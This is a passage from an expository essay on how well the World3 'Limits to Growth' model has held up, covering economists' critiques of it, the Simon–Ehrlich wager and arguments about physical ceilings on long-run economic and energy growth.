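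Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second. If BAU2, CT and a model with no limits at all give roughly the same figures up to 2020, data matching those figures cannot favour any of the three over the others. SW is easier to test because its policies start early and change the numbers soon afterwards. The finding that the world has not followed SW is therefore the firmest result of these comparisons, but also the least surprising, since the world never adopted those policies.

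Sanderson and other critics objected that World3 is very sensitive to its parameters, and *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025) repeats the objection. Branderhorst replies that such sensitivity matters for a model meant to predict dates, which World3 is not, and that the model still produced overshoot and collapse when Turner reran it with the critics' changes in 2013. This is a fair defence of the general pattern, but anyone who relies on it can no longer claim that a match with the data up to 2020 is evidence about the 2030s.

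### Measuring "resources" and "pollution"

No statistical office measures World3's combined stock of fuels and metals. Turner treated metals as unlimited and looked only at energy. He estimated that the ground had originally held between 60,000 and 150,000 exajoules of usable fuel, of which people had used perhaps 10,000 to 20,000. In 2000, 76 percent was left on the low estimate and 91 percent on the high one. The low estimate is nearer to the standard run and the high one matches the comprehensive technology run very closely, so which run fits depends largely on the estimate used.

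The low estimate also reflects more than geology, because Turner left out most coal on the assumption that environmental concerns would keep it in the ground. He pointed out that replacing fossil fuels with renewable energy would have much the same effect in the model as an unlimited stock.

Branderhorst added a measure that sums the tonnages of 21 metals. Iron and aluminium outweigh the rest so heavily that the world could run out of indium without any visible change in the total. She also gave BAU and BAU2 the same resource curve, reasoning that both start at 1 in 1900. But if two worlds use the same amount, the one with twice the stock loses a smaller fraction of it, so the curves should separate. This variable should have helped distinguish the two scenarios.

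Turner measured pollution as the atmospheric concentration of carbon dioxide (CO₂) above a baseline of 300 parts per million. Branderhorst used CO₂ and, separately, discarded plastic. Her BAU scenario fails on CO₂, where it is 59 percent too high, and narrowly passes on plastic, where it is 20 percent too low. The other three scenarios score almost the same.

CO₂ also causes harm differently from the long-lived poisons that the modellers had in mind. World3 takes 10 percent off life expectancy when pollution reaches forty times its 1970 level. The CO₂ concentration in 1970 was about 25 parts per million above Turner's baseline, so on this measure the loss would come only at 1,000 parts per million above the baseline, or about 1,300 in total. Climate scientists expect severe harm far below that, which is why Branderhorst thought the model's pollution damage was much too weak. A scenario can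 therefore match the CO₂ record and still be wrong about the harm CO₂ causes.

### Refitting the model

Researchers can adjust the model until it fits new data, instead of comparing old runs with that data. Pasqualino and three co-authors adjusted the 2004 edition this way in 2015. Branderhorst reports that they found the world had invested more in pollution control, food productivity and services than BAU2 assumed. They did not run their version into the future to see whether it collapsed.

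In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues fitted World3 to about fifty years of data. A program varied 35 selected parameters one at a time, kept whichever value brought the model closest to the data, and repeated the process until the fit stopped improving. The total error fell by 18 percent compared with the business-as-usual (BAU) scenario, from 0.332 to 0.272. Industrial output, pollution and services fitted much better, but food, resources and human welfare fitted worse.

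Some of the new values are shown here.

| Parameter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Initial resources (trillion tons) | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Potential farmland (billion hectares) | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Delay before pollution does harm (years) | 20 | 116 |
| Delay before health services take effect (years) | 20 | 38 |
| Time to develop urban and industrial land (years) | 10 | 0.5 |
| Share of working-age people in the labour force | 0.75 | 1.02 |

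The last value is impossible, because it would mean more people working than there are people available to work. The program could raise it that far because the number of workers hardly affects output in World3. The 116-year delay probably results from using CO₂ as the measure of pollution. Nebel and colleagues suggest that this simplification may explain why their pollution curve moved. They also report that the lifetime of industrial capital rose from 2 years to 15, their largest change. But World3 normally uses 14 years, so the 2 looks like an error and the real change is small.

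The recalibrated run still collapses, between 2024 and 2030, because of resource depletion. Food production and population peak a few years later than in BAU and at higher levels. Industrial output peaks higher but slightly earlier, and pollution peaks about 50 years later. Like the MIT team, Nebel and colleagues trust the model only while the curves are rising, since a society in collapse would reorganise itself in ways the equations don't describe.

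Their search also confirms that the data provide little information about the resource stock. The search settled between the standard stock and twice that amount when it began at the higher value, but slightly below the standard stock when it began there. By their measure, BAU fitted the data a little better than BAU2, the reverse of Branderhorst's ranking.

The recalibration produced a prediction that could soon be checked. In *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, a blog post that was not peer reviewed, Warm (2026) entered the new parameters into the same program, and the model showed industrial output collapsing by 2025 at the latest. No such collapse occurred. Warm suspects that the pandemic years had distorted the data. He then adjusted only the initial resource stock until the model's industrial output matched the world's production of motor vehicles. The best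 fit was 1.55 trillion tons instead of 1.3, which puts the industrial peak at about the present.

Updating a model after a miss is normal in science, and Warm is open about doing so. But he fitted only the stock value, and only to vehicle production, which depends on subsidies and on how many people already own a car. He concedes that it may take production data from 2026 to 2028 to tell which of three stock values is right. If the model can fit each further year of growth by assuming a larger stock, then a fit that keeps placing the peak in the near future is weak evidence that production is about to peak.

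### What could separate the scenarios by the mid-2030s

The most direct test is the share of the world's capital that goes into obtaining fuels and metals, because depletion stops growth in World3 by raising that share. It should climb steeply over the next ten years in BAU but stay low in BAU2 and CT. Turner calculated from his low estimate of energy resources that a noticeable rise would begin around 2030. However, Turner, Branderhorst, and Nebel and colleagues did not include this share among the series they compared. Measuring it would require separating rising extraction costs from spending on replacing fossil fuels, because building solar farms also takes capital but is not a sign of depletion.

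Industrial output per person is easier to track. In BAU it declines throughout the period, while Warm puts the BAU2 peak at about 2035. If output per person is clearly higher in 2036 than in 2026, the size of the resource stock assumed in BAU is wrong. A decline would support BAU only if it lasted longer than a recession.

Distinguishing BAU2, with its pollution crisis, from CT requires data on pollution and farming. CT assumes that technology cuts pollution emissions to 10 percent below their 2000 level by 2020 and 48 percent below it by 2040. Branderhorst considered this unrealistic, given the world's record on CO₂. Falling emissions with steady yields would favour CT, and rising emissions with widespread yield losses would favour BAU2.

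Death rates need more careful interpretation because the number of deaths per thousand people rises as a population ages, even if people of every age are healthier than before. The useful figure is mortality at a given age. Short disruptions can also mislead. Nebel and colleagues noted that the world's death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964 and that human welfare and education had begun to fall, and they saw a resemblance to the model's turning point. Covid-19 is enough to explain changes in those years. To match BAU, mortality would have to keep rising after the pandemic because of scarce food and health care.

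None of these observations could refute the 1972 forecast before 2072, and continued growth until 2036 would still fit BAU2 or a larger resource stock. The observations would test the scenarios properly only if researchers first published their parameters, their data series and the results they would count as failure.

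## Substitution, prices and technical progress: the critics and the replies

Data up to 2020 cannot show how close the limits are, so the case for World3 depends on its assumptions. Critics attacked these assumptions from the start. Some said the modellers had too little evidence for their equations. Economists added that the equations did not account for people using less of something, or finding a substitute, when it becomes scarce and expensive.

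### Measurement without data

The best-known attack on the evidence came from William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change. His article "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data", published in the *Economic Journal* in 1973, focused on Forrester's prototype, World2, because the MIT team had not yet published World3's equations. The team took about two and a half years to publish them, and Hecox (1976), in *Limits to Growth Revisited*, counted this delay among the project's most obvious weaknesses.

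Nordhaus summarised his case in an interview that Oltmans (1974) published in *On Growth*. He said that World2 assumed population grew faster as people got richer, although almost every study had found the opposite. It allowed no technical progress, although output per unit of input had risen by 1.5 to 3 percent a year for a century. It also had no prices, so people in the model kept using resources at the same rate even as the resources ran out. To see how much the population assumption mattered, he changed it in a simplified version of World2. When population stayed constant or slowly declined, people in the model became richer than anyone had ever been.

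Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied to Nordhaus in *The debate on World dynamics*. According to the blogger eoinaldo, in *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, their main charge was that Nordhaus had misused the model by taking it apart. They argued that interactions between the model's parts produce the results, so a critic has to judge it as a whole. They also accepted the label "Malthusian" and accused Nordhaus of misunderstanding Malthus.

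They had a point about births. World2 multiplies the birth rate by separate factors for food, living standards, crowding and pollution. In real countries these change together, so a critic can't test one factor by comparing it with national statistics. But this doesn't answer the complaint about evidence. A model built from guesses can be right as a whole, but showing that requires data the modeller did not use to build it. According to Sam Cole, a mathematical physicist in the Sussex group, the only real data Forrester seemed to have used were the world's population in 1900 and 1970.

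Nordhaus's result also doesn't carry over to World3, in which industry still ran out of resources when the MIT team stopped population growth.

The two sides also disagreed about how to test a model. Economists usually estimate each equation statistically from data, while system dynamicists ask whether the whole model behaves plausibly. In *The World Model Controversy*, Myrtveit (2005) concluded that the dispute was about principles and values as well as facts. In *The Limits to Growth Revisited* (2011), the chemist Ugo Bardi called some of Nordhaus's criticisms personal accusations and others unsubstantiated statements.

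### The Sussex runs and the RAND paper

The Sussex group had access to World3's equations before publication. In their book, *Models of Doom* (1973), Cole and the mathematician Robert Curnow reran both MIT models. According to eoinaldo, they found the results highly sensitive to the chosen parameters. When World2 started in 1850 instead of 1900, it collapsed in 1970. When they ran it backwards from 1900, it produced an unrealistic past. Splitting the world into rich and poor countries gave inconsistent results.

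The backward run is the weakest of these tests. A cup of coffee cools to room temperature whether it starts at 70 degrees or 90, so working backwards from a nearly cold cup can give a badly wrong starting temperature. Any model with strong negative feedback loops has this problem. Starting the model in 1850 is fairer, but the outcome depends on the values assumed for population, capital and resources in a year with poor records.

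In an experiment with more bearing on the book's conclusion, the Sussex group let technology improve by a small percentage every year in the sectors where the MIT team had left such progress out, and this postponed the collapse indefinitely. The pace of progress each side chose largely determined its result. Turner's 2013 rerun with the critics' changes still ended in collapse, which suggests that only progress that never slows can postpone it forever.

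The psychologist Marie Jahoda, writing in the same book, objected that the model left out people's ability to change course when conditions become intolerable. Hecox thought this objection incomplete because the critics did not explain why they ignored the delay before people recognise a problem.

Allen (1975) criticised the world model further in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, which the research organisation RAND published in a series for papers that its staff usually wrote on their own time. She reviewed two modified versions of the model and the criteria their makers had used to judge it as a guide to policy. She concluded that Forrester and Meadows had overstated its usefulness for policy, and that such models needed much more scientific work before policymakers could rely on them.

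### What prices do

Robert Solow, an MIT economist and a founder of modern growth theory, wrote that Forrester was "either the Christopher Columbus or the Dr. Strangelove of this business". Like Nordhaus, he objected that Forrester's assumptions produced his conclusions. The economists also had their own account of how a market uses up a finite stock.

*Is Growth Obsolete?* (Nordhaus and Tobin, 1972) sets out the argument from prices. Ore in the ground earns its owner nothing except the rise in its price. An owner who expects the price to rise by 2 percent a year when other investments pay 5 percent does better to mine the ore now and invest the money. An owner who expects a rise of 8 percent does better to wait, which makes ore scarcer today and raises today's price. In a market that works well, the price therefore rises at about the rate of return on other investments, long before the mine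 is empty. The rising price leads buyers to economise and gives engineers a reason to look for substitutes. If society had been using its resources too fast, prices would since have risen faster than the rate of return, and Nordhaus and Tobin found little sign of this in the scattered evidence they had.

World3's investors, by contrast, never look ahead. But real owners can only act on what they know. In a comment published with a later paper by Nordhaus, the environmental economist Robert Stavins noted that prices measure scarcity accurately only if the market's information is accurate. If owners wrongly expect a cheap substitute in twenty years, they will sell too much of their resource now.

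The economists sometimes exaggerated what World3 left out. The model lets capital compensate for poorer ore and fertiliser compensate for scarce land, but its manufacturers never cut their use of a resource when it becomes expensive.

### The condition for lasting growth

When the MIT team published its sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, found the model almost unchanged. He showed that a few lines of algebra could reproduce its pessimistic result, and that one further assumption could reverse it. Without land, his model is

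*Y* = *A*·*K*^*a*·*L*^*b*·*R*^*c*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

Here *Y* is output, *K* capital, *L* labour and *R* the resources used each year. *A* is the level of technology, or how much output a given set of inputs yields. If *c* is 0.1, a 1 percent cut in resource use lowers output by about 0.1 percent. Economists call this equation a Cobb-Douglas production function.

Suppose labour grows at a rate *n* along with population, resource use falls at a rate *s*, and technology improves at a rate *h*. Output then grows at the rate

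*g* = *h* + *a*·(growth of capital) + *b·n* − *c·s*

If the ratio of capital to output is constant, capital also grows at the rate *g*. Collecting the terms in *g* gives (1 − *a*)*g* = *h* + *b·n* − *c·s*, and 1 − *a* equals *b* + *c*. Subtracting population growth gives the growth of income per head:

*g* − *n* = [*h* − *c*(*n* + *s*)] / (*b* + *c*)

Income per head therefore rises only if *h* is greater than *c*(*n* + *s*). Resources hold back growth both because more people have to share them and because the total declines.

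With *c* = 0.1, *n* = 1 percent and *s* = 0.5 percent, technology has to improve by 0.15 percent a year. Nordhaus also included a fixed amount of land, with a share of 0.1, which raises the requirement to 0.25 percent. In developed countries, technology in this sense had historically improved by 1 to 2 percent a year.

If capital's share *a* is 0.2 and technology improves by 1 percent a year, income per head in the land-free version grows by 1.06 percent a year and doubles in about 65 years. Without technical progress, it falls by 0.19 percent a year and takes about 370 years to halve, which is still far slower than the collapse in World3.

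The assumed fall in resource use requires a stock close to the one in World3. If use starts at *C* a year and falls forever at the rate *s*, the total used is *C*/*s*. At 0.5 percent, that is 200 years of present use, and World3's standard run assumed 250 years' worth in 1970. With a stock of only 50 years, *s* would have to be 2 percent and technology would have to improve by 0.3 percent a year, only twice the rate needed with 200 years' worth. The economists could therefore be far less worried than the MIT team without assuming there was much more ore.

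The constant ratio of capital to output is even a little pessimistic, because people can save more and use the extra capital in place of resources. Solow showed in 1974 that with this type of production function, a constant population could keep consumption steady forever without technical progress, as long as capital's share exceeded that of resources.

But near a threshold in the model, a slightly faster rate of technical progress switches income per head from falling forever to growing forever. Nordhaus used this sensitivity to question the MIT team's confidence that their results would survive changes in the assumptions. It is an equally good reason to be careful about the economists' optimism. Nordhaus accepted this, writing that critics would have gone too far if they had claimed that decline was impossible. He thought theory could not settle the question without measurements of how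 much limited resources slow growth and how easily people could replace them.

### How large is the drag?

Nordhaus measured the drag from each resource as the difference in income between a future in which its cost rises with scarcity and one in which an unlimited supply is available at today's price. He combined earlier studies of energy, copper and land with estimates of the cost of pollution.

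| Source | Output lost by 2050 (%) | Drag on growth, 1980–2050 (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 10.3 | 0.155 |
| Other minerals | 2.0 | 0.029 |
| Land | 3.6 | 0.052 |
| Greenhouse warming | 2.0 | 0.029 |
| Local pollution | 3.0 | 0.044 |
| Total | 19.4 | 0.309 |

Growth of income per head would slow from 1.6 to about 1.3 percent a year. That would make the world of 2050 a fifth poorer than it would otherwise be, but people would still be much richer than in 1980. Nordhaus called the figures extremely tentative and warned that they left out such things as tropical deforestation and plagues. In 1972 he and Tobin had expected resources to be so easy to replace that growth per head would speed up by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Their estimate did not cover pollution, but the change from a gain to a loss shows how imprecise such calculations are.

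He also found that most resource prices had fallen relative to wages. The prices of oil and coal fell by a factor of five or more from 1880 to 1970, and those of copper, iron ore, lead and zinc fell by 1.6 to 2.4 percent a year over the century to 1989. Timber was the main exception. After 1970 most of the declines stopped, and zinc and timber prices rose sharply.

The comparison with wages shows only that an hour's work bought more copper, which would have happened even if copper's price had kept pace with the prices of other goods. The break around 1970 also matters, because research cited by Stavins suggests that resource prices tend to follow a U-shape, falling while exploration and technology improve quickly and rising once those gains become harder to find. A century of falling prices could be the falling part of such a curve, so it doesn't show that prices will keep falling.

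### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

Julian Simon, an American economist, was more optimistic than Nordhaus. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) he argued that shortages raise prices, high prices make people look for solutions, and the solutions usually leave everyone better off than if the shortage had never occurred. The title refers to human ingenuity, and Simon thought a growing population would supply more of it.

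In 1980 Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968), accepted with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each at September 1980 prices. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it. The inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell, although the world's population had grown by about 800 million. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

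Simon won easily, but his timing helped. Nordhaus found that nearly all resources became cheaper relative to wages between 1980 and 1989, but he warned against giving that decade much weight because the business cycle had probably influenced it. The price of tin also fell because an international agreement that had supported it broke down in 1985. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later applied the bet's terms to ten-year periods going back to 1900, and found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. Simon would have lost a lot of money on a bet from 2000 to 2010, when China's growth drove up metal prices.

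The terms of the bet partly explain how Ehrlich could have won so often. A metal's price can fall by at most 100 percent but can rise by any amount. If one of the five metals had tripled in price and the other four had each fallen by 40 percent, the total would have been $1,080, and Ehrlich would have won even though most of the metals had become cheaper.

Ten years of metal prices are therefore weak evidence for or against scarcity, and they are no evidence about pollution. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed another bet, on fifteen trends that included global temperature and carbon dioxide. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy.

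### When substitution fails

The growth condition assumes that *c* stays at 0.1 however scarce resources become. Whether this is true depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers switch between inputs when relative prices change. If the elasticity is 1, as it is in a Cobb-Douglas function, a 10 percent rise in the relative price of resources leads producers to use about 10 percent less of them relative to other inputs, so the share of spending on resources stays the same.

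If it is below 1, producers cannot cut back as fast as the price rises, and resources take a growing share of income. In the formula, *c* then rises towards 1. At *c* = 1, technology must improve by *n* + *s*, or 1.5 percent a year, which is ten times as much as before and in the middle of the historical range. Nordhaus called this the first of four "lethal conditions" under which growth ends unless technology overcomes it. The others are a similar dependence on land, population growth that consumes every gain in income, and pollution per unit of output that nobody can reduce. Even a perfect market can't help in these cases, because price signals don't remove an absolute scarcity.

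Nordhaus and Tobin had tried to measure the elasticity. Their simulations fitted the historical pattern best with either an elasticity well above 1 or technology that saved resources faster than it saved other inputs. Their statistical estimates favoured the high elasticity. But the evidence came from a period when resources were cheap and their use was growing, so it can't establish how easily people could manage with a small fraction of the resources used then.

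The growth model eventually requires output to grow while resource use falls. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, output grows by 2.06 percent a year and resource use falls by 0.5 percent. After a century, each dollar of output uses about a thirteenth as much of the resource as at the start. This seems possible, particularly if people spend more on services and better products and less on heavier ones. After five centuries, each dollar uses less than 1/300,000 as much, and nobody has any evidence that this is possible. *Limits to the growth debate*, a 1970s essay in *Resources*, took a more defensible position. It conceded that nothing can grow forever but denied that there were global physical limits within any period that people could usefully foresee.

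Energy is the hardest input to do without, but sunlight supplies far more of it than people use. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen thought resource limits would ultimately end human civilisation, yet he calculated that the earth's entire stock of natural resources was worth no more than a few days of sunshine. The drag from energy in Nordhaus's table therefore comes from the cost of replacing cheap fuels, not from an absolute shortage.

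Living species have no such replacement. Some need a minimum population to find mates and withstand predators, and below it they decline even if people leave them alone. Hunters wiped out the passenger pigeon without having to shoot every bird. Stavins thought overshoot and collapse could happen in such cases. He noted the irony that "exhaustible" minerals had lasted well, while forests and fish were often in danger.

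### Sinks without a price

Whether prices signal scarcity depends on ownership. A mining company that leaves ore in the ground can sell it later, but a fishing crew that leaves a fish in the open sea loses it to the next boat. The air and the oceans are also sinks, places that absorb waste, and for most of history anyone could use them for free. When use is free, no price rises as a sink fills up, so users get no warning from the market and anyone who finds an alternative gets no reward from it.

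The economists Nordhaus and Tobin saw little reason to worry about resources that markets priced, but thought the abuse of unpriced ones was a much more serious problem. They blamed the missing prices rather than growth itself, and wanted polluters to pay for the damage they caused. They wrote that economists could probably say very little from economics alone about global catastrophes, such as pollution melting the polar ice caps.

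The fourth lethal condition shows how such a sink can stop growth. Suppose that a pollutant becomes catastrophic above a certain amount, nature removes a fixed share of it each year, and emissions per unit of output cannot fall. Output then has a ceiling:

maximum output = (share removed each year × catastrophic amount) / emissions per unit of output

Nordhaus tried this with carbon dioxide. He supposed that an extra 600 billion tons of carbon in the atmosphere would be catastrophic, that two-thirds of emissions stay in the air, and that carbon remains there for about 120 years. The world could then emit 7.5 billion tons a year indefinitely, about a quarter more than it did in 1992. If carbon per unit of output could not fall, output could never rise more than about a quarter above its 1992 level. He stressed that nobody had shown these assumptions to be realistic. Within fifteen years, however,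 the world was emitting more than 7.5 billion tons a year, because carbon per unit of output had fallen too slowly to offset the growth in output.

Rising incomes do not reliably solve environmental problems. According to Stavins, water gets safer as countries get richer, and most air pollution first rises and then falls. Unsafe water and air pollution mostly harm people who can press their own government to act. But carbon dioxide emissions kept rising with income throughout the range of incomes economists had observed.

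Nordhaus's estimates are also least secure for pollution. Martin Weitzman, an environmental economist who was a commentator alongside Stavins, argued that spending on clean-up understates the harm. When cleaning up is difficult, the best response is partly to grow more slowly, and the lost growth doesn't appear in any budget. On some assumptions, the true drag is two or three times the spending. Tripling the figure for local pollution would raise the total drag from 0.31 to 0.40 percentage points, but income would still grow.

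The estimate for greenhouse warming has attracted much stronger criticism. The economist Steve Keen, in MacroBusiness' *Dr Keen* (2020), accuses Nordhaus of misrepresenting the science to justify a smooth relationship between warming and economic loss. He thinks the damage could plausibly be at least ten times what economists forecast. Ten times the figure in the table would be a loss of 20 percent of output in 2050, roughly as much as all the drags in the table together. That loss alone would not reverse growth. A catastrophic threshold might, but a smooth damage curve assumes that no such threshold exists.

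### Can technical progress be assumed?

The economists' case depends on *h*, the rate at which technology improves. They could point to a long record of technical progress, and the MIT team had no comparable evidence that it was about to stop. Weitzman later estimated that technical change was perhaps forty times as large as the adjustment needed to offset the depletion of exhaustible resources. Leaving continuous progress out of a model that runs for two centuries was a serious omission.

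However, past values of *h* can't be used directly as a forecast. Economists measure *h* as the growth left after accounting for the inputs they can count. If a factory saves money by releasing its waste into a river for free, some of that saving will look like better technology. Estimates of past progress therefore include an unknown amount of damage that nobody paid for.

The growth condition also leaves out the difficult transition from rising to falling resource use. Around 1970, oil use was growing by 3.9 percent a year. If all resource use had gone from growing at that rate to falling by 0.5 percent a year, income growth in the model would have dropped by about 0.55 percentage points. The historical growth rates that people project into the future come from a period when resource use was still rising.

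Progress can also slow down. Output per hour in the American private economy grew by 2.9 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 but only 0.9 percent from 1973 to 1989. Nordhaus reports that studies attributed about a quarter of a percentage point of the slowdown during the 1970s to "depletion", which included the cost of pollution control. Resources therefore accounted for a small part of the slowdown, and economists had not foreseen the rest.

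Weitzman found the paper convincing but asked why ecologists and economists read the evidence so differently. He suggested that ecologists see every species run into the carrying capacity of its environment, while economists see a history of obstacles that people overcame. He added that many nineteenth-century economists had expected growth to end in a stationary state, mainly for lack of land, and that the profession had reversed its view once and might do so again. His best guess about future growth was close to Nordhaus's, but he thought he was less certain of it.

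## Resource limits in arguments about humanity's long-term future

Nordhaus and the MIT team disagreed about the next century or so. Writers on humanity's long-term future apply the same arithmetic to thousands of years, and to much faster growth than World3 simulated. Some conclude that our era is very unusual, others that technology can allow growth far beyond the limits proposed in 1972. Another worry is that survivors of a catastrophe might find the easily extracted coal and oil already gone.

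### Growth at present rates cannot last

The best-known version of this argument comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), reasons roughly as follows:

1. The world economy grows by about 2 percent a year, so it doubles every 35 years.
2. After 8,200 years at that rate, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size.
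3. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could reach the matter beyond it in that time.
4. Each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's whole world economy, which is very hard to believe.
5. Growth at this rate must therefore end within about 82 centuries. It may fade away, speed up and hit the limits sooner, or stop in a collapse.

Karnofsky infers that ours is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar calculation in his 2009 Overcoming Bias blog post *Limits To Growth*. He assumed that the economy doubles every 15 years, which multiplies it by 10^200 in ten thousand years. At that rate, it would pass Karnofsky's factor of 10^70 after about 3,500 years.

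Most critics dispute step 4, because economic value need not grow with the amount of matter. Bryan Caplan, another economist, replied to Hanson at Econlib (2009) by imagining a universe with one person, who lives as a god in a very good virtual reality machine. More atoms would add little to such a life. The number of atoms doesn't strictly limit variety either, since a thousand on-off switches have about 10^301 possible settings.

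In a follow-up, Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, asked what so much value would mean. Suppose the best second of your life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and suppose every atom in the galaxy were a person enjoying a whole year of such seconds. Growth of 2 percent a year would get there in about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be 20 billion times better still. (He counts 300 million seconds in a year when there are about 32 million, but correcting this moves the date by only about 114 years.)

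Karnofsky concedes that this doesn't prove such growth is impossible. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) go further in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, arguing that known physics puts a finite limit on economic growth and a far larger, but still finite, limit on value in a broader sense. If they are right, Caplan's machine only postpones the end of exponential growth.

### Murphy's heat calculation

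If energy use kept growing, it would reach physical limits within centuries. Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, calculated the timescale in 2011 on his blog, Do the Math. American energy use had grown by 2.9 percent a year since 1650. For the world, he started from 12 terawatts and assumed growth of 2.3 percent a year, because that gives a convenient factor of ten per century. At that rate, covering all land with solar panels of 20 percent efficiency would meet demand for 275 years, and covering land and sea with perfectly efficient panels would meet it for 400. After 1,350 years, the world would need the Sun's entire output.

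Fusion or some undiscovered source would not remove the ceiling, because the energy turns into heat after people use it. According to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), engineers can reduce waste heat but never eliminate it, and with present technology it roughly equals the energy consumed. The earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get hotter to radiate more. Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), gives the average surface temperature in kelvins as

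*T* = [(*S* + *p*) / 4*σ*]^(1/4) + 33

Here *S* is the sunlight the earth absorbs, about 960 watts per square metre of the disc it presents to the Sun, and *p* is human waste heat spread over the same disc, which was about 0.1 watts in 2000. The constant *σ* is 5.67 × 10^−8, and 33 is the warming from greenhouse gases. If *p* grows tenfold every century, the formula gives these results:

| Years after 2000 | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight (%) | Warming from waste heat (°C) |
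|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | less than 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 300 | 10 | 6 |
| 400 | 100 | 50 |

The average temperature reaches the boiling point of water about thirty years after the last row. As with the lily pond, there is very little change for most of the period.

Life would become impossible well before the oceans boiled. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, note that in more detailed climate models, runaway warming begins once the earth absorbs the equivalent of 10 to 21 percent more sunlight, which brings the date forward to about 300 years from now. For milder warming, *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) puts the limit on energy use at about 12,000 terawatts for 7 degrees and 22,000 for 12 degrees, compared with about 20 today.

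Shading the planet would hardly help, since blocking all sunlight delays boiling by only about 17 years in Murphy's formula. In *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, a dialogue by Murphy that Resilience republished, an economist suggests beaming the heat away. A physicist objects that lasers and radio waves carry high-grade energy, while the heat left over from using energy is low-grade. Solar panels add little heat, since the earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but the supply of sunlight limits how much energy they can provide. Abbot and Malani note that moving industry into space would remove the heat problem.

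Murphy calls the calculation an illustration and "in no way" a prediction. Growth in energy use has slowed over the past fifty years, and he expects energy use to peak long before heat becomes a problem. He uses the calculation to argue that growth in physical activity has to stop within a period that is short for a civilisation.

### Can the economy grow when energy use cannot?

Murphy thinks economic growth would end soon after energy growth did. Suppose half the economy consists of physical goods when their supply stops growing, and the economy as a whole keeps growing at 2.3 percent a year. Physical goods would make up 5 percent of the economy after a century and 0.5 percent after two. Food and energy would be almost free, although everybody needs them and nobody can produce more. One rich person could then buy the entire supply and raise the price. Murphy concludes that the physical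 share must stop falling before it reaches zero, and that economic growth then stops.

Abbot and Malani, a geophysicist and an economist at the University of Chicago, call this a category error, because output in dollars is not a physical quantity. A new pill that prevents dementia would add enormous value and need hardly any energy. They start from an identity:

growth in power use = population growth + growth in income per head − growth in output per unit of energy

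From 1965 to 2020, population grew by 1.54 percent a year, income per head by 1.73 percent and output per unit of energy by 1.20 percent, so power use grew by 2.07 percent a year. If population stopped growing and output per unit of energy kept rising at 1.2 percent a year, income per head could rise at the same rate, more than tripling in a century, with no increase in power use.

The disagreement is about whether that 1.2 percent can continue. Murphy observes that electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient and that LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. Abbot and Malani reply that people can also switch to things that need less energy. The answer again depends on substitution, and Murphy is right if people can't easily replace energy and materials. Farming weakens his argument that a necessity can't become a tiny part of the economy, since it now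 accounts for only about 1 percent of American output. But farming's share fell while farmers produced much more food, so the example doesn't show what would happen with a fixed supply.

Abbot and Malani also built a model in which more workers produce more ideas, but each new idea is harder to find than the last. A parameter, β, measures how quickly the difficulty rises:

| β | When waste heat stops growth |
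|---|---|
| 0.9 | Never |
| 1.0 | After more than 1,000 years |
| 1.045 | After about 300 years |
| 1.1 | In under 200 years |
| 2.5 | In under 100 years |

They chose 1.045 because it reproduces past progress, while 2.5 is the median of published estimates across industries. They think the whole range supports cautious optimism about the next thousand years.

The model is so sensitive partly because it holds income growth fixed. Power accounts for only about 2 percent of output in its estimates, so if technical progress slows by a tenth of a percentage point, power use has to grow five percentage points faster to make up for it. If technology stalled in a real economy, growth would be much more likely to slow than fuel use would be to rise fiftyfold. The early dates are therefore not believable as forecasts of overheating, but the later ones depend on the same unstable calculation. *Energy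 Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) stays closer to the historical link between output and energy and finds that output growth of 2 percent reaches a heat limit within a few centuries at best, unless output becomes largely independent of energy use.

### What this implies about the coming century

Resource limits alone provide very little evidence about whether growth will end this century. A hundred years of 2 percent growth would make the economy about seven times larger, and no ceiling described here rules that out. Karnofsky's step 5 sets an outer limit of 82 centuries. If growth were equally likely to end in any of them, the chance of it ending this century would be about 1.2 percent.

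Karnofsky also points out that growth has accelerated over thousands of years. A curve that David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted to the historical record reaches infinite output this century. Karnofsky takes this to mean the fastest growth possible before some limit intervenes, and he acknowledges that people dispute Roodman's choice of curve. He thinks advanced AI could cause such an acceleration by doing the work of many more minds. An economy that kept doubling every year would reach the limit on atoms within about 250 years, and one that kept doubling every month would reach it within about 20.

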